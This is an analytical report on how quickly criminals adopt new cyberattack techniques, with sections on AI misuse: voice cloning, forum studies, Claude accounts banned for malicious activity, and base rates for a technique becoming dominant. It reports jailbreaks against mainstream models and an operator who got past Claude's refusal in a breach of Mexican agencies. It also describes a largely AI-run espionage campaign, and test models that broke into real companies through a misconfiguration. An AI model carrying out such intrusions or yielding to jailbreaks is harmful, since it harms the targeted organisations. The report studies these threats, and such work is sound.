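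Security companies publish growth rates that are hard to interpret. Pindrop, which sells software that detects fake voices, reported that deepfake fraud attempts rose by more than 1,300% in 2024, from one a month to seven a day. Seven a day is about 210 a month, an increase of roughly 21,000%, so the two figures can't describe the same change. CrowdStrike reported a 442% rise in voice phishing between the first and second halves of 2024, but that figure includes phone scams that didn't use AI. Neither percentage measures the share of fraudulent calls that use a cloned voice.

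### Why the image counts moved first

A person who makes synthetic images doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Some producers the IWF observes spend months mastering their tools, but they can then make any number of files, and simpler tools need only a short prompt. A voice fraudster has to start again with each victim. They need a sample of someone's voice, the number of a relative or employee who would recognise it, a believable emergency and an account to receive the money. If each call takes five minutes, 1,000 calls take 83 hours, and most people will not pay.

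Voice cloning also helps with only one part of the fraud, convincing the victim. Criminals were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before it existed, and bad phone lines and listeners' fear made the false voice harder to detect. A cloned voice may convince some people who would otherwise have hung up, but the fraud can still fail if they don't have the money or their bank holds the transfer.

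Live conversation is also difficult to fake because the victim can ask something unexpected. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or a cough could be heard but not seen. Arup's attackers avoided unexpected questions by giving the victim almost no chance to ask any. AI that can hold a convincing conversation by itself would remove much of the human labour and make mass calling far more attractive to attackers.

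In investment fraud, criminals can already show the same fake video of a celebrity or chief executive to thousands of people, and chatbots can handle many of the conversations that follow. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Some of that money may have gone to schemes that only advertised AI, but the large share is what one would expect if AI spreads first where criminals can reuse its output.

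Access to the tools explains less of the difference. Voice cloning is also available in cheap, ordinary products, and if capability were enough, we should already see a great deal of voice-cloning fraud. A fraudster still has to move the cloned voice from one product into a phone call and choose whom to call, whereas Grok put the tool, the photograph and the audience in one place.

Synthetic images, voices and video differ most in how likely they are to leave a record. An image stays online, where an analyst can find it even if no victim complains, and a single collection can add thousands of images to the count. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found about 36 AI items per AI report in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so reports rose by 154% while items rose by only 15%.

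A phone call usually leaves nothing to examine, so counts of voice-clone fraud depend on whether victims suspect AI. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 voice-clone frauds, a tenth of the victims complain to the FBI, and a tenth of those suspect AI. The official count is 100. If publicity makes victims twice as likely to suspect AI, the count doubles even though the number of frauds hasn't changed. Counts of synthetic images have the same problem when they rely on victims' reports. Britain's Report Remove service, which helps children get explicit pictures of themselves taken down, had received more reports of faked or manipulated images by October 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*. Some of that rise could come from children learning that the service exists.

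Voice and video fraud may therefore have grown faster than the official figures can show. AI features in a larger share of the FBI's complaints (2.2%) than of the IWF's confirmed reports (0.16%), although the FBI's definition is far looser. The FBI's report for 2026 could give the first year-on-year comparison if the definition stays the same.

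## AI in malware and network intrusions

Victims have more trouble detecting AI in malware and network intrusions than in voice cloning, where they at least hear the voice. They see only the result of the attack, which can look the same as a person's work. By late 2026, many criminals used AI to help write code, but there were still few confirmed intrusions in which AI did most of the work. No available figure reliably measures AI's share of intrusions. The evidence comes from criminals' forums, accounts that an AI company banned, and the impressions of victims and police.

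### What criminals discuss on forums

The broadest evidence comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

The researchers closely examined 3,203 of the 97,895 threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 from groups that software had sorted by topic. A language model selected the other 2,603 as related to "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. About 80% of the model's selections were relevant, or roughly 2,100 threads, which is 2% of the total. The true share could be higher if the model missed some relevant threads, or if many threads in the total matched a search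 term such as "model" by accident.

The threads the model picked made it look as though criminals used AI mainly for programming, but the random threads showed that other uses were far more common.

Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", criminals package AI agents into a complete operation that one person can buy and leave running, and AI-run attacks become common. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for some coding and administration but their businesses stay much the same, so most attacks involving AI are AI-assisted rather than AI-run.

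The researchers found elements of both, but in a much more ordinary form. AI most affected schemes that were already automated and earned little per item, such as websites full of generated text that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Hacking changed little. Skilled members used chatbots to look up errors and write routine code, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from chatbots. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw.

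Chatbots marketed to criminals, such as WormGPT, attracted press coverage and many requests for free access, but there were few reports of useful results. When the developers of one such product withdrew it, they wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Users also tried jailbreaks, prompts that get a mainstream model to ignore its safety rules. After late 2024, a new jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week.

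In January 2026, forum members began adopting Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. If both samples cover the same forums, the number of new threads that matched the search rose from about 2,600 a month to 11,000.

Most of this coding was still generic, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get working programs. In a typical thread, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project, and complaints followed that it made no money. The researchers concluded that AI coding had become widespread but found no evidence of major disruption to hacking by mid-2026.

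The amount of discussion about a technique is a poor measure of its use. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest they declined because the method had begun to work well and people no longer needed advice. A forecaster who used the number of threads to measure adoption would have concluded that the technique was dying out while it was becoming routine.

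The researchers also argue that if AI had transformed hacking, criminals would be selling specialised tools and guides on the forums, as they did with earlier innovations. The lack of such a market is reasonable evidence about ordinary forum members, but mainstream products may have made one unnecessary. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others generally told them to use a legitimate company's agent.

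Open forums also reveal little about closed groups. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes leaked internal chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. Researchers who studied only public forums would have missed this use.

### AI mentions on Dread

A second forum study suggests that people who discuss hacking tools talk about AI much more than people who discuss carrying out fraud. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms:

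| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extracting the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

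The last two stages had only 8 of the 1,102 mentions, partly because they are small. They would have had about 52 if AI had come up equally often everywhere, but that figure is high largely because the hacking community discussed AI more than average. Without the hacking community, the average rate for the other five stages would give the last two 24 mentions, so people there discussed AI about a third as often.

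Monthly mentions of AI across the forum rose roughly twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. The first mention in the community about carrying out fraud came 18 months after the release, and the first in the money-laundering community came after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a technique takes to move from discussion to operations. But when a community has only three or five mentions in total, the date of the first depends largely on chance.

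A keyword search also can't distinguish using AI from talking about it. It counts a post that calls WormGPT useless but misses a money launderer who uses ChatGPT to write to a bank without mentioning it on the forum. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that the low numbers could reflect a real limit on AI's usefulness, a delay, or the way people discuss their work on a semi-public forum.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

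AI companies can see what users ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Of the accounts studied, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Users therefore used AI much more often to prepare attacks than to make decisions inside a victim's systems.

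The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Anthropic shared some of its results with Verizon for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, so Verizon's similar median of 15 is probably not independent confirmation.

Anthropic also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI users were moving towards more dangerous work, although they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

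The share above the risk threshold rose from 33% to 56%, but techniques changed less. Developing tools became 12% less common, and looking up user accounts, which usually happens after a break-in, became 8.9% more common. The share above a threshold can jump when many scores rise only slightly, so the increase probably overstates how much behaviour changed.

These percentages describe only Claude accounts that attracted Anthropic's attention and that Guru and colleagues then chose because they had enough detail to classify. They don't describe criminals in general, and because every account used Claude, they can't show what fraction of criminals use AI.

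Counts of banned accounts can misrepresent how criminals use AI. Suppose 100 criminals use Claude to write malware and another 100 use it to translate ransom demands. Anthropic catches half of the first group but only 5 of the second, because a translation request looks harmless. Malware developers then make up 91% of the banned accounts, although they are only half of the criminal users. The count also omits criminals who use other AI services or none.

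According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many intruders log in with stolen passwords. So even if AI had written all the malware used that year, at most 18% of detected intrusions would have involved AI-written malware.

### Espionage in 2025 and a breach in Mexico

The best-documented AI-run intrusion is an espionage campaign that used Claude to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that it had disrupted the campaign. Guru and colleagues write that people set the objectives, while Claude carried out most of the steps and chose what to examine next. The attackers broke into government and critical-infrastructure systems. A person directed the final copying of data, so people still made some of the most important decisions.

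This attacker received the maximum risk score of 100, but the campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk. The campaign differed from those accounts because the AI linked the steps together with little help. A forecaster who tracked only the number of techniques per account would have missed this difference.

Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign was, and Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate. CSIS considers a Chinese state-sponsored group the likely culprit. The case therefore shows that a well-resourced attacker could run much of an operation with AI, but it provides little evidence about how many ordinary criminals were doing so.

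A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 involved more human control. According to CSIS, a single operator used ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work across hundreds of servers, but personally directed every stage. The attack was therefore AI-assisted, although AI let one person do far more than would otherwise have been possible. Claude initially refused to help, but the operator got past the refusal and began the live attack in 40 minutes, so the safeguards that frustrated forum members evidently didn't delay a capable attacker for long.

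CSIS, writing after April 2026, still called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational". In October, a former White House cyber chief warned in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* that such attacks were already happening. Neither source gives a count of these attacks, and both views are consistent with a small number of real cases.

### Three claims from industry and police

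Some published figures seem to show that much of cybercrime already relies on AI. The best known come from Interpol and the security companies CrowdStrike and Semperis.

*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The article doesn't define the term or give the number of attacks, so the rise can't be used to calculate what share of all attacks came from these adversaries.

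An AI-enabled adversary may carry out some attacks without AI, so counting all of its attacks can overstate the growth in AI use. Suppose a company tracks 100 groups that each carry out 10 attacks a year. It has seen 9 of them use AI by the end of 2024, and 17 by the end of 2025. If it counts every attack by those groups, the total rises from 90 to 170, or 89%, even if each of the eight new groups used AI only once. The headline of the press release from CrowdStrike (2026) omits this distinction and says that "AI-enabled attacks" rose 89%.

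CrowdStrike found that attackers used AI to improve existing methods, and its examples suggest the effects were modest. One Russian spy group built malware that queries a language model, but Palmer reports that CrowdStrike considered it no more effective than conventional malware.

The claim about ransomware comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems. According to the report, 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". The report is based on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*).

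The survey counts organisations rather than attacks, and 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one attack. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them reported AI in only one attack each, AI would have featured in 84 of 300 attacks, or 28%.

"In some way" also seems to cover two different situations. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems. These figures add up to exactly 84%, which may be a coincidence but is also what Semperis would get by adding two separate groups together. An attacker who exploits a company's chatbot has found a new target but may not have used any AI to do it. The 40% is therefore closer than the 84% to a measure of criminals' AI use.

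Even the 40% depends on what victims can know, because they see encrypted files and a ransom note but rarely learn how the attacker prepared. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports another survey with the same weakness. To judge whether AI made an attack more effective, victims would have to compare it with one that the same criminals might have carried out without AI.

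*AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that "AI-driven" crime makes up 55% of reported digital crime in Africa, according to an Interpol assessment that draws on data from 36 member countries. This figure covers much more than intrusions, and the article doesn't define "AI-driven" or explain how the countries identified such crimes.

Online scams were the most common type of crime in Interpol's data, so the result depends heavily on how officials classified them. A scam could count as involving AI because AI wrote one message, because the victim suspected AI, or because police believe scammers generally use it. The article also lists the ransomware groups Qilin and Akira as examples of AI-driven ransomware, which suggests the label may cover everything a group does.

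In the FBI's data for 2025, only 2.2% of complaints mentioned AI. Differences between African and American crime might explain some of the 25-fold gap, but different definitions are more likely to explain most of it. Muncaster also gives Interpol's figures for total reported cybercrime losses, which rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. The figures don't measure how much AI contributed to the rise.

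### AI models that broke into real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems without any criminal directing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases during security tests. The testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

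These incidents are strong evidence that AI can carry out an intrusion, but they don't belong in a count of criminal attacks. They happened during tests run by AI companies, and nobody chose the victims in order to rob them. Including them would raise the count whenever AI companies did more testing or disclosed more mistakes.

The most capable models may also reach criminals later than they reach researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, but at first gave access only to selected companies. Hughes and colleagues compare laboratory demonstrations of AI hacking with Rowhammer, which worked for researchers but never became a common criminal tool. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a demonstration as adoption, but Rowhammer required rare expertise, and an AI agent can supply some of the expertise an attack needs.

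### What defenders can and cannot see

Each group of observers sees a different part of an attack:

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests to their own models | Other companies' models, models that criminals run on their own computers, and often the outcome of the attack |
| Incident responders | What the intruder did in the victim's network | Whether a person or an AI wrote the commands |
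| Forum researchers | Public discussions and advertisements | Closed groups and people who don't discuss their methods |
| Victims | The damage and any ransom demand | How the criminals prepared |

Calculating AI's share of intrusions would require combining evidence from AI companies and incident responders. AI companies know about some attacks that used AI but not how many attacks there were in total. Incident responders can count the attacks they investigate but often can't tell which ones used AI.

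Malware sometimes contains clues that AI helped write it. CSIS reports that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, shared encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT. But such flaws mainly reveal poor AI-written code, and they become less useful as evidence as models improve. AI can also make code from different groups look alike, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they compromised, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Either an AI agent or an ordinary script could act that quickly.

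The few confirmed cases of AI use are compatible with very different totals. Suppose responders investigate 1,000 intrusions and find signs of AI in 20. If AI leaves recognisable signs in half the attacks that use it, the true number is 40, or 4%, which is below the takeoff threshold. If it leaves them in only one attack in 40, the true number is 800, or 80%, and AI is dominant.

The available evidence doesn't show whether AI-assisted intrusion is rare, common or already dominant. Forum members widely adopted AI coding in 2026, so AI assistance is unlikely to be rare if it includes help with an ordinary script. But that is a judgement about how criminals work, and it can't be converted into a share of attacks.

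AI-run intrusions seem to have been rare, at least until early 2026. An AI that runs an attack on a large network usually has to move between computers, and only 54 of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts had used Claude for that. Many of those 54 may have asked for help with a single step. The data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether criminals began to run more attacks with AI later that year.

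## How fast the cases moved and what set the pace

Most of the techniques that took off did so within months, and most peaked at well under half of the attacks counted. The evidence is uneven, though, and few cases have a takeoff date and a peak from the same dataset.

This table uses the highest measured share in place of the ceiling and leaves cells blank where evidence is missing. Data are "good" if they are a series of shares from one method, "fair" if they have gaps, assumptions or a change of measure, and "weak" if they have no share or no known error rate.

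| Technique | First known use | Takeoff | Takeoff to peak | Highest share | Later fate | Denominator (data quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1989 | | | 48% | Still growing | Verizon's breaches (fair) |
| Ransomware rental | 2015 | | | At least 52% | Still in use | Coveware's cases (fair) |
| Threat to leak data | 2019, after a bluff in 2015 | Early 2020 | 21 months | 84% | Data theft in 76% of cases in 2026 | Coveware's cases (fair) |
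| Business email compromise | 2010 | 2019 | | About 5% | 2.5% in 2025 | Complaints to the FBI (fair) |
| QR phishing | By 2022 | 2023 | Under a year | 12.4% | Level in 2024 | Phishing seen by Egress (fair) |
| Reflection off time servers | By 2013 | February 2014 | 1 month | 18% | 10% a month later | Attacks on Arbor's customers (good) |
| Browser mining | 2017 | | | | Collapsed by 2019 | (weak) |
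| Office macros | | | | | Nearly gone by 2023 | (weak) |
| OneNote files | 2022 | | | | Restricted in April 2023 | (weak) |
| ClickFix | 2024 | Early 2025 | Under 6 months | 8% | Halved, then partly recovered | Attacks ESET blocked (fair) |
| Rowhammer | None by criminals | Never | | | Still a research topic | (weak) |
| AI-written spam | By 2023 | | | At least 51% | At its highest in the last month measured | Spam Barracuda detected (good) |
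| AI-written business email compromise | By 2023 | | | At least 14% | | Messages Barracuda detected (good) |
| Phishing with signs of AI | By 2025 | December 2025 | Same month | 56% | 40% a month later | Samples of reports from Hoxhunt's users (weak) |
| AI-made abuse videos | By 2024 | Late 2025 | | 6.8% | | Criminal videos the IWF assessed (fair) |
| Cloned voices and faked calls | 2019 | | | | | (weak) |
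| AI-run intrusions | By 2025 | | | | | (weak) |

The 84% comes from Coveware's *Law enforcement pressure forces ransomware groups to refine tactics in Q4 2021* (2022) and is the share of attacks that included data theft, while the figures for late 2020 and early 2021 cover threats to leak data. The rental share is the combined share of Sodinokibi, Egregor, NetWalker, Maze, Conti, Phobos and LockBit, which all worked with affiliates and together made up 52% of Coveware's cases in the last quarter of 2020. The true share was probably higher, because this sum leaves out smaller rental brands.

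### Long waits and short rises

Several techniques existed for years before they spread. For ransomware, the delay was 24 years. Four years passed between Chimera's empty threat to leak data and Maze's first real leak. The FBI was receiving complaints about business email compromise (BEC) nine years before they reached 5% of its total. But we can measure the delay only for techniques that eventually spread, so we can't tell from these cases what fraction of dormant techniques ever spread.

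After takeoff, how fast a technique spread depended largely on whether criminals had to build a new business around it. The leak threat, QR phishing, reflection off time servers and OneNote files all fit into operations that already had tools, targets and a way to make money. The leak threat took 21 months to peak, and the others took less than a year. Techniques that needed a new business spread more slowly. Ransomware rental went from a free kit in 2015 to more than half of Coveware's cases in 2020, and complaints about BEC grew for at least five years.

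Browser mining was new and reached tens of thousands of sites in two months, but it is only an apparent exception, because Coinhive had already built the business and site owners just had to join it. With so few new businesses to compare, the pattern is suggestive at best.

Even the slower cases moved quickly by the standards of legitimate technology. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) fitted logistic curves to the number of internet addresses per person in 1,647 cities. It estimated that the internet took an average of 16.1 years to go from 1% to 99% of its ceiling within a country, compared with about 100 years for steam power and 60 for electricity. On a logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 48% of that time, or 7.7 years for the internet. The leak threat made the same rise in about a year, with a ceiling of 84%. BEC took about 6.6 years if its ceiling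 was 6%, which is roughly the internet's pace.

Among the non-AI techniques, only ransomware rental and the threat to leak stolen data were used in more than half of any stated set of attacks, and in both cases the set was ransomware attacks. Neither can have passed half of the breaches in Verizon's data, because ransomware reached only 48% of them. The two AI techniques above 50% were also measured against narrow sets, one against the spam that Barracuda detected and the other against the phishing that Hoxhunt's users reported.

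A count of techniques in threat reports points the same way, but less clearly than it seems to. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) found that 15 techniques made up 33.2% of all mentions, an average of 2.2% each. But shares of mentions are bound to be low. If every report lists 20 techniques, one that appears in every attack still accounts for only 5% of mentions. The study's evidence on decline is more useful. It found that none of the widespread techniques was becoming less common and that none of the techniques it tracked had become completely obsolete. Common techniques can still decline sharply, though, as Office macros did when they almost vanished from malicious email.

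### What a criminal start-up needs

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship. It examines what enables a crime to start, what barriers to entry it has, how it can scale, what bottlenecks slow it, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits its growth.

Researchers writing on Light Blue Touchpaper, Cambridge University's security research blog, say that a malware gang, unlike an ordinary start-up, can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. They liken this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The shortage of money helps explain why gangs change existing businesses faster than they build new ones. A gang that already collects ransoms can pay for a leak site out of its next ransom, but a gang with an untested idea has no income to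 spend on it.

Ransomware could use encryption and cheap delivery by email long before 2013, but large ransoms were hard to collect until criminals could demand Bitcoin. A crime that needs several things can't spread until the last one is available, which may explain why some of the delays were so long.

Rowhammer is hard to automate, and its barriers to entry kept it from spreading. But by mid-2020, according to Coveware, newcomers to ransomware no longer needed deep technical expertise, because they could get free kits and buy stolen logins cheaply.

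Renting out ransomware helped it grow because no participant had to learn every part of the crime. In early 2021, specialists scanned the internet for flaws in VPN appliances, the devices that let employees connect to company networks from outside. They sold the access they gained to ransomware affiliates. Coveware notes that LockBit's affiliates could then profit from flaws they didn't have the skill to exploit. Maze divided the work further, with separate people for hosting, storing stolen data, building websites and negotiating.

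Attackers can adopt a technique with less effort by copying another group. Emsisoft's *Ransomware statistics for 2020* lists six groups that had set up their own leak sites by the end of March 2020, about four months after Maze began publishing files.

In business email compromise (BEC), the bottleneck is the supply of bank accounts that can receive stolen money. Suppose a gang has enough accounts for 20 transfers a month. If it sends ten times as many emails and persuades 200 victims to pay, it can still collect from only 20 of them. Getting more accounts is dull work, and Hughes and colleagues consider such work, including administration and dealing with customers, a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses.

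QR phishing grew while defenders were absent, which lasted only until a few large companies updated their filters to read the codes.

The leak threat reached saturation at a share of about 84%, partly because some gangs had a reason not to copy it. ReliaQuest's *Ransomware Q4 overview* describes how one group, FIN12, spent much less time inside victims' networks because it skipped data theft.

Falling income did not reduce the share in the same way. Coveware's *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023) reports that the proportion of ransomware victims who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 37% in late 2022. The leak threat spread during the same period because adding it to an attack takes little extra work and can be worthwhile even if few victims give in. Limiting a crime's profits therefore does not necessarily limit how often criminals use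 a particular technique to commit it.

### A surge the six elements don't explain

The attacks reflected off time servers fit this framework badly. The weakness was already public, so a forecaster who went through the six elements in mid-2013 would have had good reason to expect these attacks to grow, but no reason to expect the growth in December specifically.

The peak is also hard to explain. The technique's share of attacks rose from 3% to 18% even as the supply of vulnerable servers fell by 90%. A shrinking supply limits growth only when criminals are already using most of it. For example, if a million servers can each support one attack a day and criminals launch 5,000 attacks a day, losing 90% of the servers still leaves 20 times as many as they need.

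*Attributing Hacks* (2016), a study of attacks on websites, suggests another way a surge can start. Skilled hackers often keep an exploit to themselves while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When few are left, they sell or publish the exploit, and the makers of attack kits add it. Less skilled attackers then use the kits on the remaining sites, producing a second wave. Attackers' behaviour therefore changes in steps rather than gradually. Someone may have released a tool in late 2013 for attacking through time servers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

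The framework also gives its elements no weights, so an analyst can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards, attributing growth to weak defenders or failure to a bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues hope it will help people spot crimes that could become as serious as ransomware, but ransomware was already a major problem when they published in 2021.

ClickFix is a fairer test of the framework because it appeared later. In 2024, its low barriers, ease of imitation and lack of a simple technical fix were all reasons to expect growth, and it did grow. But they gave no indication that ESET's detections would fall by more than half in late 2025. On this evidence, the framework is better at identifying techniques that could grow than at predicting when they will start growing or by how much.

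### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for abrupt changes in a much longer record, from the height of the pyramids to the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled, and called a jump "large" if it equalled at least 100 years. It called a large jump "robust" if a researcher also judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

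Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts chose the trends from about 90 suggestions because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound.

Some of the trends cover centuries, so the 32% is also not the chance of a jump in any given year. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points.

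The choice of trend matters as much here as it does for criminal techniques. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses the sizes of British warships as a proxy, and these had been growing faster than exponentially. Against that trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

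Some jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Planes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missiles would bring a similar jump. Criminal techniques may have thresholds too, such as the point at which an attack earns more than it costs.

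In other ways, though, technical records differ greatly from criminal adoption. One machine can set a record, and the record stands even if nobody builds another. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it would add only one ship to a count of adoption, and it never filled its holds and lost money for years. A technique's share rises only if many criminals, or a few very active ones, choose it. That share can't exceed 100%, and it falls when they switch to other techniques.

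Grace's results also suggest that jumps are more common in the features of individual products than in broader outcomes. The 16 trends that tracked product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Penicillin produced no such jump in American syphilis deaths. Whitney's cotton gin may have produced a moderate jump in the amount of cotton one person could process in a day, but people kept using other methods for at least 60 years.

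The attack techniques also differed from the technology trends in what followed a jump. Fifteen of the 38 technology trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace takes this as a tentative sign that a jump makes further fast progress more likely. QR phishing, ClickFix and reflection off time servers instead rose steeply and then levelled off or fell.

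The study's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, contained no jumps of ten years or more. But the image data end in 2012 and the chess data in 2018, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

### A base rate for dominance

Seven non-AI techniques each grew to more than 5% of a stated set of attacks: ransomware, ransomware-as-a-service, threats to leak stolen data, business email compromise (BEC), QR phishing, reflection off time servers and ClickFix. The count excludes AI cases because forecasters would use the base rate to predict them. Browser mining, macros and OneNote files have no measured share, so they can't be classed as passing or missing 5%.

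Two of the seven, rental and the leak threat, became dominant. With m dominant techniques among n that took off, a simple estimate of the base rate is

(m + 0.5)/(n + 1)

For two out of seven, this gives 2.5/8, or 31%. The extra terms prevent the estimate from being exactly 0% when no technique became dominant, or 100% when all of them did, because seven cases are too few to justify such certainty.

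They are also too few for a precise estimate. This formula is usually paired with the Jeffreys interval, the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters m + 0.5 and n − m + 0.5. That distribution shows how plausible each possible base rate is, given the count. For two out of seven, the interval runs from 6% to 65%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as dominance:

| Outcome | m | n | Estimate | 95% interval |
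|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of any stated set | 2 | 7 | 31% | 6–65% |
| More than half of any stated set within a year of takeoff | 1 | 7 | 19% | 2–50% |
| More than half of a broad set, such as all breaches or all phishing | 0 | 7 | 6% | 0–29% |
| More than half of any stated set, with ten failures added | 2 | 17 | 14% | 3–33% |

Only the leak threat is known to have become dominant within a year of takeoff. Rental may have done so too, but nobody measured its share in its early years. No technique accounted for more than half of a broad set, although ransomware came close. When m is zero, the lower end of the interval is 0% by convention.

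These estimates are best read as upper bounds, because researchers and journalists tend to study techniques that became notable. If ten other techniques passed 5% of some set of attacks and faded before anyone wrote about them, including them would raise n from 7 to 17 and reduce the estimate from 31% to 14%.

Adding ten techniques that never took off, such as Rowhammer, gives the same 14%, but the figure then estimates how often any attempted technique becomes dominant, whether or not it first takes off. With 100 failures instead of ten, the estimate would be 2.5/108, or 2.3%. The real number of failures is unknown but probably large. Hughes and colleagues describe true disruptions in cybercrime as "extremely rare" and say that many experiments fail before they can scale.

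The interval accounts for chance but not for links between cases. The same gangs spread both rental and the leak threat, so these two successes are weaker evidence than two unrelated ones would be.

Borderline cases could also raise the estimate. BEC barely reached 5%, and QR phishing passed that level in Egress's data but probably not in Microsoft's. Without those two, the estimate is 2.5/6, or 42%. If macros once carried more than half of email malware, which is plausible but unmeasured here, adding them to the original seven cases gives 3.5/9, or 39%.

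## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

The base rates so far come from techniques that did not depend on AI. Applying them to AI misuse assumes that criminals will adopt AI much as they adopted leak threats or QR codes. There are good arguments for both faster and slower adoption. Some people would also object that "AI misuse" is too broad to have an adoption curve.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

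Several earlier techniques could not be widely adopted until a missing component became available. Ransomware needed a way to collect large payments, and browser mining needed Coinhive. But criminals already have AI tools. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes widely available tools that let hackers attack around the clock and breach company networks within hours.

In the past, access to a new technique hasn't been enough to make attackers adopt it. Scanning QR codes became routine about three years before phishers used them in large numbers, and mass attackers tend to keep an old exploit for as long as it works.

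AI also improves without any effort by the criminal. A gang that wanted better ransomware had to write or rent it, but a gang that uses an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools) can switch to a newer model and leave everything else unchanged. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). By April 2026, according to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos had exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These were different tests of different companies' models, so they don't give a rate of progress.

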